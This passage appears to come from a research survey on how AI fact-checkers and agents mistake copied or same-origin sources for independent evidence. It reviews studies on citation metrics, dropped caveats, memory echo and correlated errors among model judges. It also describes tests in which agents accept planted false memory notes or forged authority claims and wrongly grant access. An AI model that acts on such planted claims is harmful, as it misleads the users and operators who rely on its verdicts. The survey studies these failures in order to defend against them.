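Here w is the weight the model gives to what it already believed. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had a w between 0.20 and 0.65, so each new message reduces the weight of whatever came before it, including earlier messages.

When two independent sources propose the same answer, the second deserves full weight, but under the formula it adds only 20% to 65% of what the first did. The formula alone would give a copy the same partial discount, because it doesn't account for where a message came from. The models' heavy discounting of exact repeats therefore suggests that they also react to the repetition itself. A model like this can undercount real confirmation, which is as much a calibration failure as overcounting copies.

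Kawada and Kellis also found that a model accepts wrong answers more readily when they match mistakes it was already likely to make. No label on the documents can reveal this kind of dependence. If a web page took the footbridge story from a blog that was also in the model's training data, the page will seem to confirm the answer the model was already likely to give, even when the verifier has retrieved only that page.

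Wording explains some of the remaining disagreement. Exact copies are the easiest to discount because the repetition is visible in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted them but accepted every claim that came in three wordings, while Llama 3.2 did the reverse. A test that uses only exact copies can therefore make a model look safer than it would be on the web, where the travel site and the estate agent each reworded the blogger's story.

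The form of the answer also affects the results. On a true-or-false question, a small rise in confidence, from 49% to 51%, flips a model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of claims after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate by at most 7 percentage points. Asking for a probability avoids both problems, but experimenters can score the probability only if they know the correct one, and so far that has meant telling the model how the reports were made.

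The best results come from the least realistic test, in which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were told how the reports depended on each other and scored nearly perfectly. The models that had to judge unlabelled copies, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were smaller or older, so the results don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of better information. Shao and colleagues never gave Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol copied reports without saying where they came from, so the near-perfect scores don't show how either model would judge the five footbridge pages.

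## Do claim verifiers check where their sources came from?

Most claim verifiers don't check whether their sources share an origin. They check whether each source supports the claim, and some also check its publisher's reputation. That leaves the language model to notice any copying, which many models do badly. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that source criticism, the work of deciding which sources to trust, has not traditionally been part of automated fact-checking. Most benchmarks don't test for shared origins either, so a verifier that counts copies as confirmation may not score any lower.

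### Perfect citations to a false story

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support an answer.

- Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone.

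"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports how people graded answers from four search engines in early 2023. The engines wrote their own answers and cited sources for them. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision), so readers often couldn't confirm a statement by following its reference.

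Suppose a verifier answers the footbridge question in two sentences, one stating that the bridge opened in 1911 and the other that it was the first welded bridge in the country. After each sentence it cites all five pages, all of which contain both statements. Recall is 2 out of 2 and precision is 10 out of 10, even though the second statement is based on someone's vague memory of a school trip.

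A more careful verifier might add that none of the pages gives a source for the story. That would be the most useful sentence in the answer, but it would lower recall to 2 out of 3 because no page can be cited for it.

Copies can also raise precision. An answer with one good citation and one irrelevant one has a precision of 50%. If it also cites four copies of the good page, precision rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%.

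Liu, Zhang and Liang designed these measures to show whether readers can check an answer against its sources, and they work well for that. But neither measure depends on whether the cited page is true or where its author got the information.

### Correct answers with one root source

Real search assistants often cite several pages with one origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 correct answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. In 85 of them (33%), the supporting citations led to several web addresses but only one root source. Another 27 answers had no valid citation or only one supporting source. Of the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting sources, 37% therefore had no independent confirmation.

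The sample contained only correct answers, so it can't show how often a shared root leads to a wrong one. But a developer who checked only whether the answers were accurate and whether the citations supported them would find no problem with any of the 85.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues also compared eight groups of earlier benchmarks and training methods, and found none that tested whether sources had independent origins. Their own benchmark of 1,160 cases tests this by having a judging model go through a series of checks and stop at the first failure. The checks include whether at least two sources support the main claim, whether those sources have separate origins, and whether the answer deals with any conflict between them. The best open-weight model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, stopped at the right place in 87% of cases. The much smaller Qwen3-4B did so in 38% of cases before training on the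 task and 84% after.

They then used the trained Qwen3-4B to reward another model for answers that passed more of the checks. Before this training, 43% of the answers that cited at least two supporting sources lacked independent roots, and afterwards 35% did. The improvement was probably limited because the model had a fixed set of pages for each question. If all the useful pages came from one root, it had no second root to cite.

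### How verifiers combine sources

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a verifier that searches Wikipedia, the medical index PubMed and Google. It searches each source for both the claim and its opposite, so that it also finds evidence against the claim. Within each source, it removes any sentence that both searches returned, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. Taken literally, their formula drops both copies instead of keeping one. The verifier then pools the remaining sentences from all three sources and gives them to a language model, which picks a verdict.

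This removes a sentence the system found twice, but not a reworded copy. The system also doesn't check whether a page found through Google took its information from Wikipedia. It treats all three sources equally, and Biswas and Uzuner leave estimating source reliability to future work.

The system's confidence is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its chosen verdict. The system also calculates this separately for each source's evidence and treats a wide spread as a sign of disagreement. Confidence was highest when all three sources led to the same verdict. That is sensible when sources are independent, but Wikipedia and newspapers agreed on the name "Brazilian aardvark" because the newspapers had copied it from Wikipedia.

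Pooling evidence from several sources didn't reliably improve the verdicts. Biswas and Uzuner tested five models on four sets of claims, and the pooled evidence beat the best single source in only 10 of the 20 combinations. On a set of political claims, the models averaged about 40% accuracy with Google alone and 30% with the pooled evidence.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a system that checks a claim against one document and searches the web only when that document leaves doubt. The system splits the claim into small facts, and a compact model estimates the probability that each fact is supported. A probability between 0.25 and 0.80 triggers a search of approved sites such as PubMed, the World Health Organization and Wikipedia. The system adds a summary of the results to the original evidence and scores the fact again. If the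 web results contradict the document, the system returns a verdict of "not enough information".

Vinod and Erk don't describe any step that removes duplicates or checks whether the search results have the same origin as the document. Suppose a fact scores 0.6 based on one paper's abstract, and PubMed returns a second paper about the same experiment. The score could then pass 0.80 as though another laboratory had confirmed the result.

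Other systems rely on a publisher's reputation. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a verifier that filters websites by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades publishers on accuracy and political bias. It then reads only the top-ranked credible source for each search query. This limits how many copies of the same story it reads, but two queries can still lead to two copies.

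Some verifiers do check where their sources came from. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates the independence of scientific sources as high, medium or low, based on shared authors, shared institutions and how closely citations link the papers. Sources that overlap get less weight. Du and colleagues tried the system on a paper in which the company Kipu Quantum claimed that a quantum computer had solved certain problems faster than ordinary methods. The system found four supporting papers, all led by Kipu and sharing at least four of the original paper's six authors. It reported "zero independent corroboration", and both of the independent evaluations it found contradicted the claim.

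A verifier should do this with the footbridge pages, but Du and colleagues demonstrated it on only one case. Their method also needs author lists and references, which an estate agent's website doesn't provide. And their system bases its confidence partly on agreement among several language models, which it treats as independent even though such models share much of their training text.

*GPE* (2026), a benchmark of planted evidence, takes the simpler approach of instructing the search agent to "avoid same-origin retellings" and the judging model to consider the independence of the evidence as well as its amount. A model can follow these instructions only if it recognises a retelling, which is difficult when neither page names a source.

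### When copies make a conflict look smaller

Copies also affect how a system measures disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer acknowledges conflicts among its sources. They split the answer into claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. One score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The other is an average over all claims of

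contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and lower is better for both.

Suppose an answer states the footbridge story as fact, and the only documents are the blog post and an engineer's survey that contradicts it. The second score is 1/2. Adding the four rewrites lowers it to 1/6, so the answer seems to fit the evidence better, although the rewrites add no new information about the bridge. The first score does not change, because the claim has documents on both sides with or without the rewrites.

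Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore "treats all grounding documents equally", regardless of their reliability. When they told models about the conflicts ConflictScore had found, the models changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But in one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal too.

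They also tried having a model assess how trustworthy each document was before it revised its answers. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. A better assessment might help more, but five copies of a document on five trustworthy sites would still count as five documents, because rating a document's trustworthiness doesn't trace its origin.

### What web-searching assistants cite

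*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* provides the most direct evidence on the reputation of cited sources. Vykopal and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025 on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local issues. They gave each chatbot six versions of every claim, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who already believed it.

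The study rated the cited websites, mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out those without a rating. It then split the answers into factual statements and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each statement.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Statements the cited pages support | Statements credible pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
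| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 85% | 75% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 74% | 72% |

Perplexity cited the fewest sources and had the best results on all four measures of quality. Non-credible sources were rare on average, but about 15% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site, compared with about 4% for the other two assistants. In conversations about the war, the four assistants together cited disinformation sites about 130 times, and roughly three quarters of those citations were to sites tied to Russian propaganda.

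Fact-checkers had already written about all the claims the assistants were given, which probably helped the assistants. Both OpenAI models cited a fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. An assistant checking the footbridge claim would have no such article to cite.

The ratings apply to whole websites, and the study didn't trace where any page got its information. GPT-5 would therefore get the same scores whether its twenty sources had twenty separate origins or only two.

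### Two papers from one trial

Sources can share an origin even when nobody has copied anything. A large clinical trial often produces a main paper and then others about side effects, particular groups of patients or longer follow-up. These papers all use patients from the same trial, so a flaw in how doctors chose the patients would affect all of them.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna and colleagues tested whether models allow for this. One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model started with the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The researchers had two more papers to offer, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from a separate trial, ARISE. Two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease, had the same structure.

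Each model did two tasks in separate conversations. In the recognition task, it received both further papers and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. In the combining task, it received the starting evidence plus one further paper, and had to judge the claim and state whether the claim had independent corroboration. The table covers all three cases and excludes answers that broke the required format.

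| Model | Recognised the independent trial | Counted the same-trial paper as independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 30 | 5 of 5 |

All five models over-credited the same-trial paper every time, including the three that had never failed to recognise the independent trial.

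When the experimenters added an exact repeat or nothing at all, GPT-5.5 never counted this as new evidence. It also ignored favourable results about the wrong patients and considered results that went against the claim. But a second paper from the same trial misled it, because the text and the findings were new.

The prompts explain part of the gap, because only the recognition prompt stated that another paper about the same trial is not independent. When Krishna and colleagues added such a rule to the combining prompt in the kidney case, GPT-5.5 avoided the mistake in all five answers, but Qwen3-4B kept making it.

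Two later cases, on HIV and lung cancer, included an instruction to group the papers by trial before judging the claim. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 went from four errors in five answers to none in both cases, and still gave the independent trial full credit. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error every time with or without the instruction.

The study gave each model the same few prompts repeatedly, so GPT-5.5's 15 errors come from only three medical claims and don't show how common the problem is. The main measure was a yes-or-no label, which shows whether a model miscounted the studies but not how much the miscount raised its confidence in the claim.

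### Are credible outlets protection enough?

Limiting a verifier to reputable outlets helps, because they tend to check what they publish. It would remove most propaganda sites, and one report from a careful newspaper is worth more than one from a blogger. But even among reputable outlets, how much further reports add to the first depends on whether they share its origin.

Counting copied reports as independent evidence inflates confidence more when the outlets are reliable. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a newspaper is right 90% of the time. Its report raises the odds to 9 to 1. If four equally reliable newspapers copy the story without checking it, the odds should stay at 9 to 1. A verifier that treats all five reports as independent multiplies the odds by 9 five times and gets about 59,000 to 1. That implies an error rate of about one in 59,000, when the actual rate is about one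 in ten. If the sources were right 65% of the time, the same mistake would inflate the odds only about 12-fold, instead of more than 6,500-fold.

Credible outlets copy from other sources. *The Independent* and the *Daily Express* both printed the aardvark nickname, and the BBC repeated Wikipedia's wrong date for the Casio watch. Much of the copying that outlets do is ordinary practice, since newspapers pay news agencies for stories they can reprint.

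Well-known outlet names don't reliably make language models more careful about where their sources came from either. Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports of each false claim to Reuters, AP and BBC News, and phi4 accepted 55% of the claims, down from 90% with invented outlets. When the three reports were worded differently, phi4 accepted 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Gemini 2.5 Flash all of them. Some of this trust is reasonable, because Reuters deserves more trust than an unknown outlet.

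A reputation filter would also have let through the medical papers that misled GPT-5.5. The main erenumab paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the later analysis in a specialist headache journal. A verifier can tell that both papers come from the same trial by checking the trial's registration number, without knowing either journal's reputation.

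## How can confidence rise between steps without new evidence?

Confidence in a claim can rise within a single system even if it never reads two copies of one source. A model can drop the "may" when it rewrites a tentative finding, or one model can approve another's guess and the system then files the approval as evidence. A system can also save a claim, find its own note later, and save it again. Each later step works from the previous step's output, which doesn't show how weak the original evidence was.

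### One finding, four wordings

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist described extra empty space behind the breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. A paraphrase by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attributed the space to COPD.

The table shows how the finding might be worded in two more steps that many AI systems have, a stored note and a final report. The first two wordings are simplified, the last two are invented, and the percentages are rough guesses at what a reader would infer.

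| Step | Wording | Implied chance of COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | The extra space may reflect COPD, among other diagnoses | 40% |
| Summary | The extra space is due to COPD | 90% |
| Stored note | Patient has COPD (chest X-ray, 3 March) | 95% |
| Final report | Because the patient has COPD, we recommend... | 99% |

Nobody examined the patient again between the first row and the last. The summary added most of the unwarranted confidence. The later steps were reasonable given what they received, since a note-taker who reads "is due to COPD" has no reason to write "may". The final report mentions the disease only as a reason for something else, so a reader is unlikely to question it.

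A verifier that compares each text with the one before it would find an error only in the summary. If it starts from the stored note, it will find the final report fully supported. It has to go back to the radiologist's own words to catch the error.

### How often do models drop caveats?

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original papers and abstracts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping a quantity ("60% of patients improved" becomes "patients improved"), changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

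When summarizing research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries for doctors.

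Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. After a plain request to summarize them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies.

These figures measure departures from the original text, not errors. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" is a fairly minor change. *From 'May' to 'Is'* measures expressed certainty more directly and on newer models. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then asked another model which version sounded more certain. The second model's judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did, although the raters often disagreed.

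Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The three larger models in the table show how much this depends on the task.

| Model | Science rewritten as news: raised | Lowered | Radiology paraphrased: raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

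Models don't always inflate confidence. GPT-5.4 made news stories more cautious about twice as often as it made them bolder. But in radiology, where dropping a "may" could change a patient's treatment, all three models mostly erred towards certainty.

Repeated rewriting can raise confidence further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of inflating a sentence, the figure after five would be 67%, so some sentences seem much more likely to be inflated than others. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite.

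An explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but roughly 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty. This balance might help a system that averages over thousands of claims, but it doesn't help a patient reading a single claim from which "may" has been dropped.

One possible cause is that models overrate broad conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general scientific statements more favourably than either lay readers or scientists did.

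Summaries can also omit who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents did not support. Although the models rarely invented names or numbers, they more often misdescribed a document or stated someone's opinion as fact. For example, they presented a senator's view from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. One researcher labelled all the answers, and the sample is small, so the study is better evidence of the kind of error than of its frequency.

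Omitting the speaker also hides copying. Suppose two newspapers quote the same senator and a model summarises both articles without naming her. A verifier that reads only the summaries will find two statements that agree and no sign that they came from one person.

### What a stored note leaves out

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether an agent's memory keeps track of who said what. They wrote pairs of conversations containing the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. The claim comes from the user in one version and from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third-party report, in the other. The agent is allowed to update the user's profile only in the first case.

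The experiment combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave outside claims more authority than their sources allowed. The remaining combination avoided this mistake only because it saved no outside claims.

On average, 17.8% of the outside claims gained authority in this way. The systems saved only 26% of such claims, so they upgraded about two thirds of those they saved. When Zhan and colleagues made a simple memory writer keep the claims, the share upgraded rose to 55.8%. When they also told it to record the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the share fell to 9.9%, and it kept almost as many claims. The models could mostly preserve this information when prompted to.

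The wording of a note matters because agents act on it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, when a note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models wrongly gave her access in 81% of requests. Crediting the claim to a forged "system of record" made no difference. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, two models never wrongly gave her access, and the other three did so in 24% to 40% of requests. Most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a flat statement, though a careful reader would take it as a warning.

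This can happen without an attacker. If Alice really was an administrator and lost the role in a conversation that was never recorded in the memory, the old note still reads as a current fact.

In some handoffs, one component sends the next only its choice, such as a search query, so there is no hedge like "may" to preserve. When Shi and colleagues passed an uncertainty signal along with the output, overconfidence fell in every model they tested.

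### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that the design of many AI agents makes such gains in status unavoidable. They define semantic laundering as a claim with weak warrant passing through a boundary, such as a tool call, and coming out with strong warrant, even though no step in between adds a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference.

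Suppose an agent suspects that the footbridge story is true and calls a tool named "history expert". The tool is another language model, and it replies that the bridge was the first welded one in the country. The agent's software logs the reply as a tool result, just as it would an entry from the county's building records, and the agent then cites the reply as evidence.

Romanchuk and Bondar make three assumptions about how such systems work:

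1. The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing, so either can stand in for the other.
2. The system accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, regardless of what kind of tool it is.
3. The system decides whether it may assert a claim outright, assert it with conditions, or refuse to, and statements generated by a language model can influence that decision.

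Suppose one model makes a claim and sends it to a second model inside a tool. Under the second assumption, the reply counts as an observation, and under the third, it can raise the claim's status. But under the first assumption, the reply is the same kind of statement as the claim, so the system is using its own output to support its claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that replacing the second model with a better one can't remove this circularity, and that using one model to judge another's answers is unsound for the same reason.

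They trace the fault to the second assumption and sort tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reads the state of the world. A computation transforms observations by a fixed rule, such as sorting or filtering. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements. Only observers and computations can supply observations, so the circle would not arise if the system labelled its generators, which is one of the defences, and kept their output out of its evidence.

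### Is a second model's opinion worthless?

Romanchuk and Bondar describe their result as architectural rather than empirical, and they took no measurements. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but the third assumption requires only that generated statements *can* influence a claim's status. The argument therefore shows that a circle can form, but not how often one does, how far confidence rises, or how often the claim is false.

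Their definition of warrant also rules out too much. Suppose a second radiologist looks at the same X-ray and, without seeing the first report, also suspects COPD. She has made no new observation in their sense, because the image is the same, and she has used no newly validated rule, so by their definition she has added nothing. But her agreement is evidence under Bayes' rule, as long as she would have been less likely to suspect COPD in a patient who didn't have it.

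They could reply that warrant is not probability, because they count only a claim's connection to observations as warrant. That use of the word is legitimate and may suit an auditor who must trace a decision back to its grounds. But a claim verifier has to report a confidence, and a second opinion can justifiably change that confidence.

A tool's class also doesn't settle whether its output is new evidence. A language model that looks up the footbridge in the county's records brings back a new observation, although its answer is generated text. A tool classed as an observer may observe the wrong thing. A query to a patient database that returns "Patient has COPD" shows what the database contains, which may be a sentence that a language model wrote last week. Similarly, a web search for the footbridge returns five web pages, not an observation of the bridge.

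*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tests whether adding a second model helps when all the models work from the same fixed evidence. The study compared six arrangements, in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them, each against a single judge. The gain over the judge was 10 points in the arrangement whose errors least resembled its judge's, and 3 points in the one whose errors most resembled them. This is evidence that a second model can help without new observations, though six arrangements are few, and a small judge working alone did just as well as the audited system.

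Choosing an auditor from a different model family did not reduce the overlap in errors. A system's designer therefore has to judge whether two models are independent by how often they make the same mistake, not by whether different companies made them.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models from HuggingFace, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

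Models from the same company or with the same design shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This is the kind of self-approval that worried Romanchuk and Bondar.

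How strongly agreement between two models supports a claim also depends on how often both are wrong at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors.

If two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions made unrelated errors, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer by chance a third of the time, or on 3% of all questions. Their agreed answers would then be right in 49 cases out of 52, or 94%.

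With a correlation of 0.39, both are right about 57% of the time and both wrong about 17% of the time. If they share the wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer about 10% of the time, so an agreed answer is right only 85% of the time. The chance of error is 15%, not 6%. (The two measurements come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.)

A claim verifier usually has an even harder case. On a true-or-false question there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. If each is right with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that an agreed verdict is right is

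[p² + ρp(1 − p)] / [p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)]

Estimates of ρ vary widely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average of 0.42 between leading commercial models from different companies, but only 0.07 between those models and open-weight ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast events. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The table applies some of these figures to two models that are each right 70% of the time. The last column uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to compare the second verdict with a fully independent one.

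| Correlation between errors | Chance that an agreed verdict is right | Value of the second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 84% | 1 |
| 0.07 (commercial and open-weight) | 83% | 0.86 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine models) | 77% | 0.42 |
| 0.77 (forecasting) | 72% | 0.12 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 70% | 0 |

The forecasting row is the roughest estimate, because its correlation comes from errors in numerical forecasts rather than from right and wrong verdicts. Still, the second model nearly always adds some evidence, but often less than half of what a verifier would count if it assumed the models were independent.

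Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of sources. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but a verifier that treated them as independent would calculate 99.99%. Some of the errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and many of the sentences were ambiguous.

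A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

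Overlap also depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models departed from the expected response on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.74 in the forecasting study. A designer who wants to count a second model's agreement as evidence therefore has to measure the overlap for that pair of models on that kind of claim.

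### When a system finds its own notes

A single system can also produce apparent agreement. Suppose an agent retrieves a note about the footbridge, uses it in an answer, and saves a summary of the answer. Its memory now holds two notes, and the next search may return both. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory echo" for this extra prominence, which an old claim gains in searches without independent evidence.

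They measured this prominence as the share of search results descended from the old claim, giving more weight to higher-ranked results and less to results that have drifted from the claim's meaning. If a search returns five notes and only the first descends from the claim, the share is at most 0.34, and if all five do, it can reach 1.

Li, Yao and colleagues tested four memory systems on 190 questions. They planted a wrong answer in each memory and had the agent retrieve it six times. When the agent only read the memory, the wrong answer's share stayed at about 0.39. When it also saved a new note after each search, the share rose to 0.93.

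The researchers then added a verified correction to the memory. Without the extra notes, the agent answered 98% of the questions correctly. With them, it answered 64% to 68% correctly and gave the old answer about a fifth of the time. The old claim also still made up about two thirds of the search results through 30 further searches, although the agent had stopped saving notes. The planted answers came from other questions, so the study doesn't show how often echoes arise in ordinary use.

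Agents that share a memory can pass a claim between them in the same way. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents and then had another model answer questions from the shared memory alone. When the memory held one false belief and nothing to contradict it, the model repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model family. The model had no other source and always declined to answer when the memory was empty, so it was largely working as intended, and the fault lay in what the team had let into the memory.

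Rules that count independent sources before admitting a claim did not solve this problem. After near-duplicates were removed, these rules admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims but only 5% to 13% of the true ones, probably because many true claims had just one source. The rules blocked word-for-word copies of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, the answering model repeated the false claim in 65% to 72% of cases.

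Li, Wang and colleagues also tested how much the loop contributes by preventing the agents from reading the shared memory. A team of Claude Opus 5 agents then put forward 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their claims had come from reading each other's notes. But the number of false claims stored over 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. The falsehoods came from the agents' original sources, and the loop mostly added agreement.

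That seems to conflict with the large effect of saved notes in the memory echo experiment, but there a correction contradicted the old claim. The shared-memory results show a similar pattern. The answering model gave only the false version in 15% of cases when the memory held one false belief and one true one, and in 42% when it held three or more false beliefs and one true one. If nothing contradicts a false claim, a single copy is usually enough, and repetition matters more once a correction arrives.

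Li, Wang and colleagues tested the loop only with a memory that accepts every claim. The loop might do more harm in a memory that counts supporters before admitting a claim, because each agent that restated another's note would add a vote.

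## How do adversarial tests probe these failures?

A matched test can show whether a verifier distinguishes copies from independent sources. The tester gives it the same claim twice, each time with five supporting pages, and changes only where the pages come from. In one set, all five pages trace back to a single blog. In the other, the pages come from five people who each investigated the claim themselves. A verifier that reports 96% confidence both times does not account for the pages' origins.

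An ordinary accuracy score can't show this, because a verifier may get the footbridge wrong for many reasons. It might misread a page, or the story might sound plausible to begin with. In a matched test, these influences are the same in both sets, so they cancel out when the tester subtracts one confidence score from the other.

### One study, five paths

*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a matched test for AI agents that read evidence from a graph, a network of linked notes. One experiment can appear in a graph several times, for instance as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. An agent can therefore follow several paths from the same experiment to a claim without learning anything new.

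They invented 800 claims about subjects such as medicine and farming, and kept 200 of them for the final test. Each claim came in three versions: one path from one study, five paths from one study, and five paths from five studies. The two five-path versions had the same wording and differed only in the labels that showed which study each path came from. The models stated the probability that the claim was true, which gives two measures:

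redundant-path effect = confidence with five paths from one study − confidence with one path from one study

independent-source effect = confidence with five paths from five studies − confidence with five paths from one study

The redundant-path effect should be zero, and the independent-source effect should be clearly positive. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths | Redundant-path effect | Independent-source effect |
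|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | +7.47 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% | −1.85 | +6.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% | −4.49 | +7.96 |

Five separate studies are much better evidence than one, so a verifier that ignores all repetition discards useful evidence along with the copies. The independent-source effect reveals this failure, which the redundant-path effect can miss. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, had an almost perfect redundant-path effect, but only because it answered about 90% whatever it read.

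Qwen3-4B gave copies nearly as much weight as confirmation from separate studies. Five paths from one study raised its confidence by 7.5 points, and five separate studies raised it by only 0.4 points more.

Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini responded to separate studies but lost confidence when they saw copies, so part of their independent-source effect only offsets that loss. Going from one study to five separate ones raised GPT-5-mini's confidence by only 3.5 points. If GPT-5-mini started from even odds, its 76.2% confidence after one study means that the study multiplied the odds by about 3.2. Five independent studies of that quality would multiply the odds by more than 300 and justify 99.7% confidence, but the model's confidence was 79.6%.

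The models may have had some reason for caution. Wang and colleagues kept the wording identical so that only the origin changed, but five studies that use the same sentence look like copies regardless of their labels.

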